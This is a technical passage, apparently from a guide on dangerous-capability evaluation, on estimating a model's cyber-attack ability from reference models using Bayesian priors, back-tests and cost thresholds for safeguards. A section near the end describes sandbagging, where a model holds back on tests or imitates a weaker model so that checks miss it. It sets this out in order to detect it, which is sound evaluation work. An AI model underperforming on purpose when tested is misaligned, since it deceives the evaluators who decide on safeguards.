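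*New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, summarises NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication that recommends related methods. The publication distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also have to allow for the choice of questions. A threshold for T refers to long attacks in general, so the evaluator needs generalized accuracy.

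NIST applied generalized linear mixed models, a family of hierarchical models, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower intervals. This precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, though NIST says the mixed models provide some ways to check them. Mixed models can also show where the variation in results comes from. One set of language models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about logical validity, but on the table problems their results varied more from problem to problem and less between attempts at the same problem. For a test like the table problems, adding new questions improves the estimate more than repeating the same ones.

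*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared a hierarchical Bayesian model with three other methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of related results. This is encouraging for small tests, but the paper also promotes AISI's software, and an estimate can be stable because the prior limits how far the data can move it.

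These examples mostly pool results across questions and subjects. The same mathematics can use one AI model's results to estimate another's, but this needs a stronger argument that the models are exchangeable, and there are usually far fewer models than questions.

### Combining T's results

Suppose the evaluator decides that the transfer error has a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log-odds scale. The calculation then takes five steps.

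1. **Start with the references' prediction.** This is −1.15. Noise in the short tasks gives it a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.345² ≈ 0.12.
2. **Add the transfer error.** The total variance is 0.12 + 0.8² = 0.76, so the standard deviation is 0.87. The 95% interval widens to between 5% and 64%, and the chance that T passes the threshold rises from 0.04% to 9%.
3. **Put the direct result on the same scale.** Four successes in ten give ln(4 / 6) ≈ −0.41, with a variance of 1 / (10 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.42.
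4. **Weight each by the inverse of its variance.** The prediction gets 1 / 0.76 ≈ 1.32 and the direct result gets 1 / 0.42 ≈ 2.40, so the ten exercises carry 2.40 / 3.72 ≈ 65% of the weight.
5. **Take the weighted average.** This is 0.65 × (−0.41) + 0.35 × (−1.15) ≈ −0.67, or 34%. The standard deviation is 1 / √3.72 ≈ 0.52, which gives an interval from 16% to 59%.

T's chance of passing is now about 10%, almost the same as before the direct tests. The estimate moved closer to the threshold, but the uncertainty shrank, and the two effects nearly cancelled. If T had completed only two exercises, its chance of passing would have fallen to about 1%.

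Most of the uncertainty in the prediction comes from the transfer error. Doubling the number of short tasks to 80 would reduce the prediction's standard deviation only from 0.87 to 0.84. Ten long exercises outweigh the 40 short ones because they test the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

To claim that T is no more dangerous than C, an evaluator needs a narrow interval for the difference between them. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that two models perform equivalently if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose C completed 13 of 50 long exercises, which gives it an interval from about 16% to 40%. Before the direct tests, T's interval ran from 5% to 64%, so an evaluator using this rule would have judged T and C equivalent, but only because they knew so little about T.

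### Where the transfer error comes from

The calculation depends heavily on the figure of 0.8, which can't be estimated reliably from three reference models. The long exercises' difficulty came out at 1.99, 2.03 and 2.02 for A, B and C. If each model took 50 long exercises, chance alone would normally scatter these figures by about half a unit, so their close agreement would be a coincidence. The evaluator couldn't infer from it that there is almost no transfer error, and would learn very little about T.

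More realistic references might imply difficulties of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, which have a standard deviation of 0.6. They would predict 37%, 24% and 15% for T. With only three values, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed figure to six times it. A 95% prediction interval for a fourth model, which allows for this uncertainty, would run from 2% to 86%, before adding the noise in T's own short-task results.

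The evaluator therefore needs information from outside the three references, ideally a record of how far earlier predictions of this kind missed. Producing that record requires a back-test on past models. Without one, the evaluator has to rely on expert judgement.

Few experts could say what standard deviation they expect on a log-odds scale, but they can more easily estimate a range. The evaluator can ask them, "If similar references predict that a model will complete 24% of the exercises, what range would contain the true figure 19 times out of 20?" An answer of "6% to 60%" corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8. Experts should answer before seeing T's results on the long exercises. If they disagree, the evaluator can repeat the calculation with each of their figures.

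The figure should be larger when T comes from a different developer or was trained in a new way. It also has to cover other errors the calculation leaves out, such as uncertainty about how difficult the long exercises are.

Software defaults are a poor substitute for this judgement. Luettgau and colleagues, in their example with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used a prior that put the typical difference between subjects at about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but the actual gap between coding and reasoning was about 1.8. The prior did little harm because they had 8,000 answers, which easily outweighed it, whereas ten exercises would not have. With a transfer error of 0.1, T's chance of passing after four successes in ten would be only 0.1%.

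### When the references disagree

Averaging the reference models can hide a useful disagreement between them. Suppose the result from a model by T's developer implies a difficulty of 1.4, while the results from two rivals' models both imply 2.3. The average is 2, which gives the earlier prediction of 24% for T. But no single reference gives that prediction. The result from the developer's model predicts 37%, and the rivals' results each predict 19%.

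If a relative does better on long exercises than its short tasks suggest, the evaluator should first check whether the gap comes from a different harness, or from chance if the models took few exercises. If neither explains it, the transcripts may show the reason. For example, if the relative does better because it keeps good notes, and T does too, the relative is a better guide than the direct tests to how T will do on long exercises.

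If the reason remains unclear, the evaluator can add a level to the hierarchy, so that each developer has its own typical deviation and its models vary around it. This gives the related model from the same developer more influence than either model from a competitor. With only one model from a developer, though, the data can hardly separate the developer's typical deviation from the model's own, and the estimate will depend mostly on the prior. It may be better to carry both predictions through the analysis and report both answers.

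### Discounting old data

Trial statisticians have developed simpler ways to borrow in part. One is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data (how probable each possible value makes those data) to a power between 0 and 1. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* gives the formula as

prior(θ) ∝ likelihood(θ; old data)^a₀ × initial prior(θ),

where θ is the quantity to estimate and ∝ means "is proportional to". If a₀ is 0, the analysis ignores the old data. If it is 1, each old result counts as much as a new one.

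For pass-or-fail tests, the formula reduces to multiplying the old counts of successes and failures by a₀ and adding them to the new counts. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes this as adding a₀ × n₀ patients from an old study of n₀ patients.

Suppose the evaluator uses C's 13 successes and 37 failures as old data for T. An initial prior that treats all success rates as equally likely adds one more success and one more failure. After T completes four of ten exercises, the estimate is

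(1 + 13a₀ + 4) / (2 + 50a₀ + 10).

| a₀ | Exercises borrowed from C | Estimate for T after 4 of 10 | Estimate if T had completed 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 42% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 35% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 31% | 45% |
| 1 | 50 | 29% | 37% |

This version assumes that T and C have the same underlying success rate, so the evaluator should use it only for a reference model of similar ability.

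The main criticism of the power prior is that a₀ is hard to choose. Researchers can give a₀ its own prior, so that the data inform its value, or repeat the analysis with several values. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials*, a simulation of children's trials that recruit too few patients, compares analyses that use the old data in full, at half weight or not at all.

The size of the old data set also matters. With 1,000 old results, even a small a₀ of 0.1 adds the equivalent of 100 exercises to T's ten.

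A more serious problem is that a fixed a₀ gives the old data the same weight however badly they fit. In the last column of the table, T completed nine of ten exercises and is clearly unlike C, but full borrowing would still put it at 37%, well below the threshold.

### Letting conflicting results override the references

A robust mixture prior deals with this problem by combining two priors. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, proposed a version for clinical trials. In general form, it is

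prior(θ) = w × reference prior(θ) + (1 − w) × vague prior(θ),

where w is the probability, before the test, that the references are a good guide to the target. The vague prior covers the possibility that they are not.

After the test, the weight changes according to how well each prior predicted the result:

new w = w × f₁ / (w × f₁ + (1 − w) × f₂),

where f₁ is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the result under the reference prior and f₂ is the same under the vague prior. If T does roughly what the references predicted, w goes up. If T does something they made very unlikely, w goes down, and the estimate moves closer to T's own result.

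Suppose the evaluator gives the reference prediction 80% of the weight and a vague prior the other 20%. The vague prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5 on the log-odds scale, which covers success rates from about 1% to 99%. Under the vague prior, T has an even chance of passing, so its starting chance under the mixture is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 17%.

After four successes in ten, f₁ is 0.290 and f₂ is 0.153. The weight on the references rises to

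0.8 × 0.290 / (0.8 × 0.290 + 0.2 × 0.153) ≈ 88%.

T's result was higher than predicted, but it was still more probable under the reference prediction than under the vague prior, which allows almost any result. T now has a 10% chance of passing under the reference prediction and a 27% chance under the vague prior. The weighted average is 12%.

After nine successes in ten, the weight on the references would fall to 35%. That figure treats the test noise as a bell curve, which is a rough approximation when a model succeeds almost every time. An exact calculation puts the weight at about 18% and the estimate for T at about 87%, close to its direct result of 90%. The reference prediction alone would have given 67%.

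Choosing the starting weight again takes judgement. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* describes a trial in which the placebo group's prior gave earlier data a weight of only 50%, because the patients in the two trials might differ considerably. A 50% starting weight for T would raise its chance of passing after four successes from 12% to 16%.

A wider vague prior increases the weight on the references, even though it may look more cautious. Raising its standard deviation from 2.5 to 10 spreads the probability so thinly that every realistic result becomes less probable. By the same approximate method, the weight on the references after nine successes in ten would then be 60% instead of 35%. The evaluator should choose a vague prior that covers plausible success rates and little else.

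### The price of borrowing

Borrowing makes an evaluation more decisive, which is useful if the references are right and harmful if they are wrong. Suppose the evaluator treats T as below the threshold if its chance of passing is under 5%. T could complete at most two of the ten exercises to meet that standard without the references, but completing three would still be low enough with them, whether or not the evaluator includes the vague prior.

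| True success rate of the model | Treated as below the threshold, without references | Treated as below the threshold, with references |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (the references are right) | 56% of the time | 80% of the time |
| 50% (the references are wrong) | 5.5% of the time | 17% of the time |

The mixture prior does not reduce the 17%, because three successes in ten do not conflict with the references strongly enough to lower their weight. The prior protects against large errors much better than against moderate ones, which are probably more common.

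Medical statisticians have known about this trade-off for years. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* cites Cuffe's warning that if researchers insist on controlling false positives even when old and new data conflict, borrowing may not improve a trial's ability to detect real effects and may even reduce it. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* explains that researchers often choose the mixture weight to keep error rates acceptable, whatever they believe about the old data.

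Regulators therefore want to see these error rates in advance. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), a commentary on the FDA draft, emphasises that before a trial begins, companies should state what counts as success, justify their priors and work out how the design would perform, often by simulation. An AI evaluator can do the same in an afternoon, since the table above uses only the binomial formula. The 50% row matters most because it covers the case where the evaluator has mistaken a dangerous model for a safe one.

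### Does the prior decide the answer?

Because the evaluator chooses the prior, a developer who wants to release a model can choose one that gives a reassuring answer. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a Bayesian analysis at least states its assumptions where others can criticise them. They also recommend prior predictive checks, which simulate results from the prior alone to see whether they look plausible. They add that treating every success rate as equally likely is also an assumption, and often a poor one. An evaluator who ignores the reference models in effect assumes that A, B and C give no reason to think T is more likely to complete 20% of the exercises than 90%.

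These are good reasons to use a prior, but they do not show that any particular prior is right, so it is best to show the answer under a range of priors. The table does this for T after four successes in ten, leaving out the vague prior.

| Standard deviation of the transfer error | Weight on the ten exercises | Estimate for T | Chance that T passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pooling) | 22% | 27% | 0.06% |
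| 0.4 | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 34% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 79% | 36% | 16% |
| 1.6 | 87% | 38% | 20% |
| References ignored | 100% | 40% | 26% |

The estimate stays between 27% and 40% whatever the evaluator assumes. The chance of passing varies much more, because it depends on the far end of the distribution, where ten exercises provide little information. So the objection applies mainly to the chance of passing. An evaluator who reported only the 2% would be relying heavily on the choice of 0.4.

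With more direct tests, the result depends less on the transfer error. If T completed 16 of 40 long exercises instead of 4 of 10, its chance of passing would be between 1% and 9% for transfer errors from 0.4 to 1.6, rather than between 2% and 20%. If the conclusion still changes within the range of transfer errors that experts consider plausible, the evaluator should report that the evidence is inconclusive.

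Some researchers would rather avoid priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) takes a frequentist approach, which judges a method by how often it would be wrong over many repetitions, although it acknowledges that one of its recommendations favours Bayesian intervals. It considers reporting no uncertainty, which is still common in AI evaluation, a much greater risk than choosing the wrong school of statistics. An evaluator of T can partly satisfy both schools by publishing the direct result alone, the combined estimate for several priors, and how often the whole procedure would clear a model that is really at the threshold.

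## Checking the method on past releases and spotting a break

In the invented example, model T's chance of passing the threshold depended heavily on the size of the transfer error, which the evaluator set at 0.8 based on expert estimates. The evaluator can check that figure with a back-test, by applying the method to past models, using only information from before each model's release, and measuring how far the predictions are from the actual results.

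### How to run a back-test

1. Choose a past date and remove every result that came later. This includes corrections to old scores and any difficulty estimates that relied on later models.
2. Write down the method, including how it chooses reference models and calculates intervals.
3. Predict the next model's result, with an interval.
4. Compare the prediction with what the model did.
5. Add that model to the references, move the date forward and repeat.

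The evaluator then records the average size of the errors, whether most were in the same direction, and how often the interval contained the result. The average size alone can hide a consistent underestimate. A method that is ten points too high for half the models and ten points too low for the rest has the same average error size as one that is always ten points too low, but only the second would regularly make dangerous models look safe.

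If the method also gives a chance of crossing the threshold, the evaluator can score it by squaring the gap between that chance and the outcome (1 if the model crossed, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the model stays below the threshold and 0.81 if it crosses. Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by stating the chance they believe. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, Costa (2026) asks forecasters to publish a frozen back-test plan that uses either a scoring rule like this or a check on the intervals.

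The second step is the hardest to do honestly because the evaluator already knows how the past models did and may pick a method that happens to fit them. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing their curves before the newer models came out.

### A back-test for model T

T's three reference models are too few for a back-test. But suppose evaluators had given six successive models an older pair of similar tests, one with 40 short tasks and the other with 50 long exercises. The table shows what the method would have predicted for each model from the ones before it. The intervals allow for chance in both tests but not for transfer error.

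| Release | Predicted share of long exercises | 95% interval | Actual share | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4–24% | 8% | −0.24 |
| 2 | 14% | 6–31% | 20% | +0.43 |
| 3 | 18% | 7–38% | 10% | −0.68 |
| 4 | 22% | 9–44% | 38% | +0.78 |
| 5 | 28% | 12–52% | 50% | +0.94 |
| 6 | 35% | 16–60% | 76% | +1.77 |

A positive error means that the model did better than predicted. The average of the squared errors is 0.89. Chance in the two tests accounts for about 0.27 of that, so the standard deviation of the transfer error is about

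√(0.89 − 0.27) ≈ 0.79.

This is close to the experts' 0.8. Five of the six intervals contained the result. That alone is weak evidence about the method's calibration, because even perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would miss at least once in six predictions 26% of the time.

The average signed error is +0.50, with a standard error of 0.36. That could be chance, but the last three predictions were all too low, each by more than the one before. If T continued the pattern, its predicted success rate of 24% would also be too low. Adding the average error raises the prediction to 34%.

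The record would have been much less useful just before release 6. The first five errors give a transfer error of only 0.41, which would have put the top of the interval for release 6 at 66%, still ten points below the actual result. A back-test can measure how far a method usually misses, but not how large the next break will be if nothing like it has happened before.

### Why the newest models have to be the targets

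Many studies test a prediction method by leaving out models at random. This makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the references then include models both weaker and stronger than the target. Suppose the evaluator had left out release 5 but kept release 6, and release 5's short-task ability was midway between those of releases 4 and 6. Drawing a straight line between their results on the log-odds scale would predict 58% for release 5, an error of 8 points. The real prediction, made before release 6 existed, was off by 22 points.

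Random selection can also leave a near-copy of the target among the references, such as the same model at a different reasoning setting. The evaluator can then estimate the target's results almost directly from the copy's. A fair back-test also removes near-copies, unless they would have existed before the real release.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much estimation error depends on which models are the targets, meaning those whose scores are estimated. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Each method estimated a target's score on the whole benchmark using the target's answers to only 50 questions. In the first test, a random 75% of the models served as references and the others as targets. In the second, the weakest half were the references and the strongest 30%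 were the targets. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

| Method | Random targets | Strongest models as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Average on 50 random questions, without references | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression from 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| The best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

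The method that did best in the first test had almost three times the error of the plain average in the second. More questions hardly helped the simple regression. With 200 questions, its error for the strongest models was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0. Item response theory did much better than regression, but still slightly worse than ignoring the references.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting did better than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the harder test. It uses the references only to correct for luck in which questions the target got. Suppose a target answers 60% of 50 questions correctly, from a benchmark of 1,000. The method learns from these answers how the references' results on a question predict the target's. Its predictions average 66% for the 50 questions and 70% for the other 950, so the 50 were probably harder than the rest.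 The estimate is

60% + 0.95 × (70% − 66%) = 63.8%,

where 0.95 is the share of questions that the target did not take. The predictions were six points too high on the 50 questions, but this does no harm, because only the difference between the two averages enters the formula.

Even so, the gain over the plain average was small. For the strongest models, asking 100 random questions without any references gave an error of 3.1 points, lower than the error of any of the methods with 50 questions. For models beyond the range of the references, a larger direct test improved the estimate more than a better use of old results did.

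Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly every method that used references made larger errors for targets that were less similar to them. Their measure of similarity is how often two models succeed or fail on the same questions, corrected for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On the short tasks, T agrees with an average attempt by C 79% of the time. Two unrelated models with T's and C's scores would agree 59% of the time, so the similarity is (0.79 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.49. Two attempts by C have a similarity of only about 0.6, so T succeeds and fails on much the same tasks as C. This check is easy to run before trusting a reference, although it covers only the short tasks.

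The harder test was more demanding than most real cases because it left a gap between the reference models and the targets, whereas a new model is usually only slightly ahead of the last one. But the methods only had to predict the rest of a benchmark from a sample of it, which is easier than predicting a dangerous capability from other tests.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao's later study, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), supports the main finding. Their improved form of regression beats the other methods when the target models resemble the reference models, but augmented inverse propensity weighting did best for predicting the top 30% of models from the bottom half or the bottom 70%. Their method tends to overrate the weakest models and underrate the strongest, and they advise against using it on models much better or worse than the references.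 Underrating the strongest models is the worse error when estimating dangerous capabilities.

Bowyer and colleagues also left out whole families of models. The best methods then differed less, but theirs generally still performed best. An unfamiliar developer may therefore be a smaller problem than an unfamiliar level of ability, at least on ordinary benchmarks.

### A back-test that went well

Some predictions for new models have been more accurate. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. Their method describes each model with two numbers and uses them to predict the missing scores. For 27 newly released models, they gave the method five of each model's own scores and a table of only older data. The median error was 4.83 points, compared with 4.6 when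 they hid scores at random.

That is close to the limit of what such data allow. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that chance alone can move a score by one to three points between runs, and that using a different harness can move it by more than five.

Several things probably made this test go better than the one with the strongest models as targets. The older table could include models released shortly before the target, so the step was smaller. The method also uses the log-odds scale, which works better for scores near 100%. Finally, the median doesn't reflect the size of the worst errors. Half of the errors were larger than 4.83 points, and a single very large one would not change that figure, although it might be the one that matters for safety.

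The predictions also covered ordinary public scores, many of which developers had reported themselves. The result is good evidence that an evaluator can estimate a new model's missing mathematics or coding score from a few other scores, but much weaker evidence that this works for the long attack exercises.

### A cyber trend that broke twice

AISI's estimates of how fast cyber ability is growing show what a break looks like. AISI measures the length of task, in experts' working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* dates its eight-month estimate to November 2025. By February 2026, AISI had shortened the estimate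 to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. About half a year earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time, but even starting from one hour, reaching eight hours would have taken 14 months at that rate.

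AISI had tested its trend by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The past trend therefore did not depend much on any one model. But this check has the same weakness as leaving out models at random, because each of the newest models is missing from only one fit. It did not indicate that the next two releases would depart from the trend. AISI did say that its curve was not a prediction, and that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

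The test was also becoming too easy. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six long tasks every time, and it also completed the sixth after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Because no task was longer than 12 hours, AISI could tell that the models had beaten the trend but not by how much.

The same jump appears in the 32-step attack described earlier, a task closer to the real danger. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three times. From Opus 4.6's ten failures, an evaluator could have said with 95% confidence that its success rate was below 26%, but it would have been a mistake to apply that bound to Mythos Preview.

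The average number of steps completed did little to reveal the jump. A model that always stops at step 16 has the same average as one that completes the whole attack half the time and otherwise fails at the start. Easier tests did not reveal the jump either. UC Today reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on AISI's "Apprentice" tasks more than 85% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

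A later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, finished the attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference from the earlier version's three. But the later version also finished three of ten attempts at a second simulated attack, which the earlier version could not complete. A prediction therefore applies to one version of a model, and evaluators should repeat at least a few direct tests when the developer updates the model.

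Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a dispute about how exceptional Mythos Preview was. Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. That match may well weaken Anthropic's claim to a lead, but it also makes a break in the trend more likely. Models from two developers departed from the trend at about the same time, which is hard to explain by a quirk of one company's training.

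### Trends that held, and how few sources there are

The same model changed METR's trend for software tasks much less. AISI calculates that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. This is only mild evidence that the trend held, because adding one model to a fit of many seldom changes the fit much. Trends also held in METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and in the advance predictions by Ruan and colleagues.

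Most of these successes involve averages over many tasks or benchmarks, where a jump in one skill has little effect. Such a jump also has little effect on Epoch's index. On Anthropic's version of that index, Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.8, although it was much better at writing working attacks. A dangerous capability can therefore jump while the trend in general capability stays smooth.

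The estimated rate of progress also depends on the trend's starting date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. An evaluator who used the full record would have expected slower progress than one who used only the data since 2024.

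A change in the test can also look like a change in the models. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both the old and new versions of its time-horizon test. A twofold difference between models on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold difference on the new one. A time horizon that doubled every five months on the old version would therefore double about every 4.1 months on the new one, even with the same models. The size of this effect is uncertain because the comparison includes only seven models. Costa estimates that evaluators would need 23 to 31 models with results on both versions to reliably detect a 10% change in scale.

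The audit also shows that back-tests have little public data to draw on. Of the 62 AI systems in its sample, only seven have both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 open-weight models has a METR time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models have no compute estimate. METR's programme produced 52 of the 71 measurements (73%), so an error in its tasks or scoring would affect most of the record. Costa chose the sample by hand, so these shares do not describe all models. Still, METR's large share is a good reason to value the rough agreement between AISI's and METR's trends before Mythos Preview, since the two groups use different tasks.

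### Changes that break a transfer

An evaluator can often find a reason to expect a break before seeing the prediction miss. The table lists five changes that can make a target model depart from its reference models.

| Change in the target | Likely error in the prediction | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| New training method | Too low | The target works through tasks in a way that no reference does |
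| Training data from the dangerous field | Too low in that field | Scores jump in one field and rise normally in others |
| New tools | Too low if the references lacked them | The target's lead shrinks when it works without them |
| Larger computing budget | Too low | Success is still rising when the run reaches its limit |
| Awareness of being tested | Too low if the target holds back | Transcripts mention a test, or results differ between obvious tests and realistic ones |

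Most of these errors make a model look safer than it is, as happened with the first reasoning models. Specialised training can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a developer trains a model on many short capture-the-flag exercises, its short-task score may rise more than its ability to carry out a long attack, and a prediction based on that score will be too high.

A relation between short and long tasks that held for the reference models at a low computing budget could fail for a new model at a high one, because AISI reports that recent models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens made models comparable over time, but AISI allowed 100 million for its 32-step attack, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Running a few tasks at several budgets would show whether the relation still holds.

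One large prediction error doesn't prove that the relation no longer holds. The evaluator should first check whether the harness, scoring rule or set of tasks has changed, then rerun a reference model under the new conditions. If the reference model gets its old score and the target's score is still far from the prediction, the difference is probably in the target. The evaluator should then check whether predictions for other new models are off in the same direction, as the one for GPT-5.5 was.

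### What an odd pattern of answers can reveal

Sandbagging is harder to detect because it changes the data that every prediction starts from. The pattern of tasks a model fails can sometimes reveal it. Suppose three models, P, Q and R, each solve six of ten tasks. The tasks come in pairs of equal difficulty, and a typical model with that score has an ability of about 0.6.

| Difficulty of the two tasks | Expected successes | P | Q | R |
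|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.9 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1.7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

P's results are ordinary. Q failed both of the easiest tasks and solved both of the hardest. A model with an ability of 0.6 fails a task of difficulty −2 about 7% of the time and solves one of difficulty 2 about 20% of the time, so the chance of doing both of these things twice is

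0.07² × 0.20² ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,000.

Q may have failed the easy tasks on purpose, but other problems could produce the same pattern. The answer key for the easy tasks might be wrong, or a missing file might make them impossible. Q might have refused them because they looked dangerous, or it might have seen the answers to the hard tasks in training. The evaluator can rerun a reference model on the two easy tasks. If the reference model now fails them too, the test is probably at fault. If it solves them, Q's transcripts should show whether Q refused or made a strange mistake. The evaluator can also rewrite the hard tasks with new details to test whether Q had seen the answers.

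R has the same results as P, but suppose R's true ability is 2.6 and it is imitating a weaker model. R would solve about nine of the ten tasks if it tried. Its answers don't reveal this, because it fails the tasks a weaker model would fail. This is why the check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues often missed models that changed their behaviour on every item.

A result far below the prediction from related models is a reason to suspect that the target is holding back, but the evidence is weak in a small test. For example, if T's true success rate matched the predicted 24%, it would still fail all ten long exercises about 6% of the time. Transfer error makes such a result more likely still.

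A back-test cannot detect consistent underperformance, because it only compares predicted test results with actual test results. If the six past models in T's record had all scored below their real capabilities to the same degree, the errors in the table could be the same.

To find out whether a model is holding back, an evaluator has to change its behaviour or its reasons for doing so. One way is to remove the signs that a task is a test and see whether the score rises. Another is to fine-tune the model briefly on correct solutions to similar tasks. Brief training is unlikely to teach a complex skill, so a large jump in the score suggests that the model already had it. Some improvement is normal, so the evaluator should give a reference model the same training and treat only the target model's extra gain as a warning.

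## Deciding whether the estimate can be relied on

After four successes in ten long exercises, the hypothetical model T had a 12% chance of being above the threshold. Whether it should get stronger safeguards depends on that figure and on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can omit safeguards that a model needed, or impose safeguards that it did not need. The cost of each mistake is how much worse things turn out than if the developer had decided correctly. If p is the chance that the model is above the threshold, then

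expected cost of omitting safeguards = p × cost of wrongly omitting them

expected cost of imposing safeguards = (1 − p) × cost of wrongly imposing them.

Safeguards are worth imposing if the first is larger, which is the same as

cost of wrongly omitting / cost of wrongly imposing > (1 − p) / p.

T's chance before rounding is 11.8%, so the right-hand side is 0.882 / 0.118 ≈ 7.5. The developer should add the safeguards if wrongly omitting them would do more than about 7.5 times as much harm as wrongly imposing them. If the evaluator also corrects the prediction for the method's past underestimates, T's chance rises to about 18% and the break-even ratio falls to about 4.5.

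A break-even ratio is useful because people only have to judge whether the real ratio is above or below 7.5, without working out exactly how bad either mistake would be.

Unnecessary safeguards can waste computing power and disrupt legitimate work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work and stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

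The other mistake can do far more harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 billion loss has an expected cost of $200 million. With that expected cost, a ratio of 7.5 would justify safeguards for T unless wrongly imposing them cost more than about $27 million.

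The developer pays for most of the safeguards, while most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore use too low a ratio.

### From costs to a safety margin

The same rule gives a cut-off for p. If wrongly omitting safeguards costs R times as much as wrongly imposing them, the developer can omit them only if p is below 1 / (1 + R). The safety margin is the distance that the estimate has to keep from the threshold to satisfy this. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve,

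safety margin = z × standard deviation of the estimate,

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves exactly the cut-off chance in the upper tail. T's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.87 on the log-odds scale before the ten long exercises and 0.52 afterwards. The table shows how high an estimate could be, in each case, without requiring safeguards at a 50% threshold.

| Cost ratio R | Highest acceptable chance of being above | Highest acceptable estimate before the direct tests | Highest acceptable estimate after them |
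|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 34% |
| 19 | 5% | 19% | 30% |
| 99 | 1% | 12% | 23% |

T's estimate of 34% is at the limit for a ratio of 9 and too high for ratios of 19 or 99. These figures leave out the vague prior, which would make the limits slightly stricter. Direct tests allow a smaller margin because they reduce the uncertainty. A fixed margin for every model, such as ten percentage points, will therefore be too strict for well-tested models and too lenient for the others.

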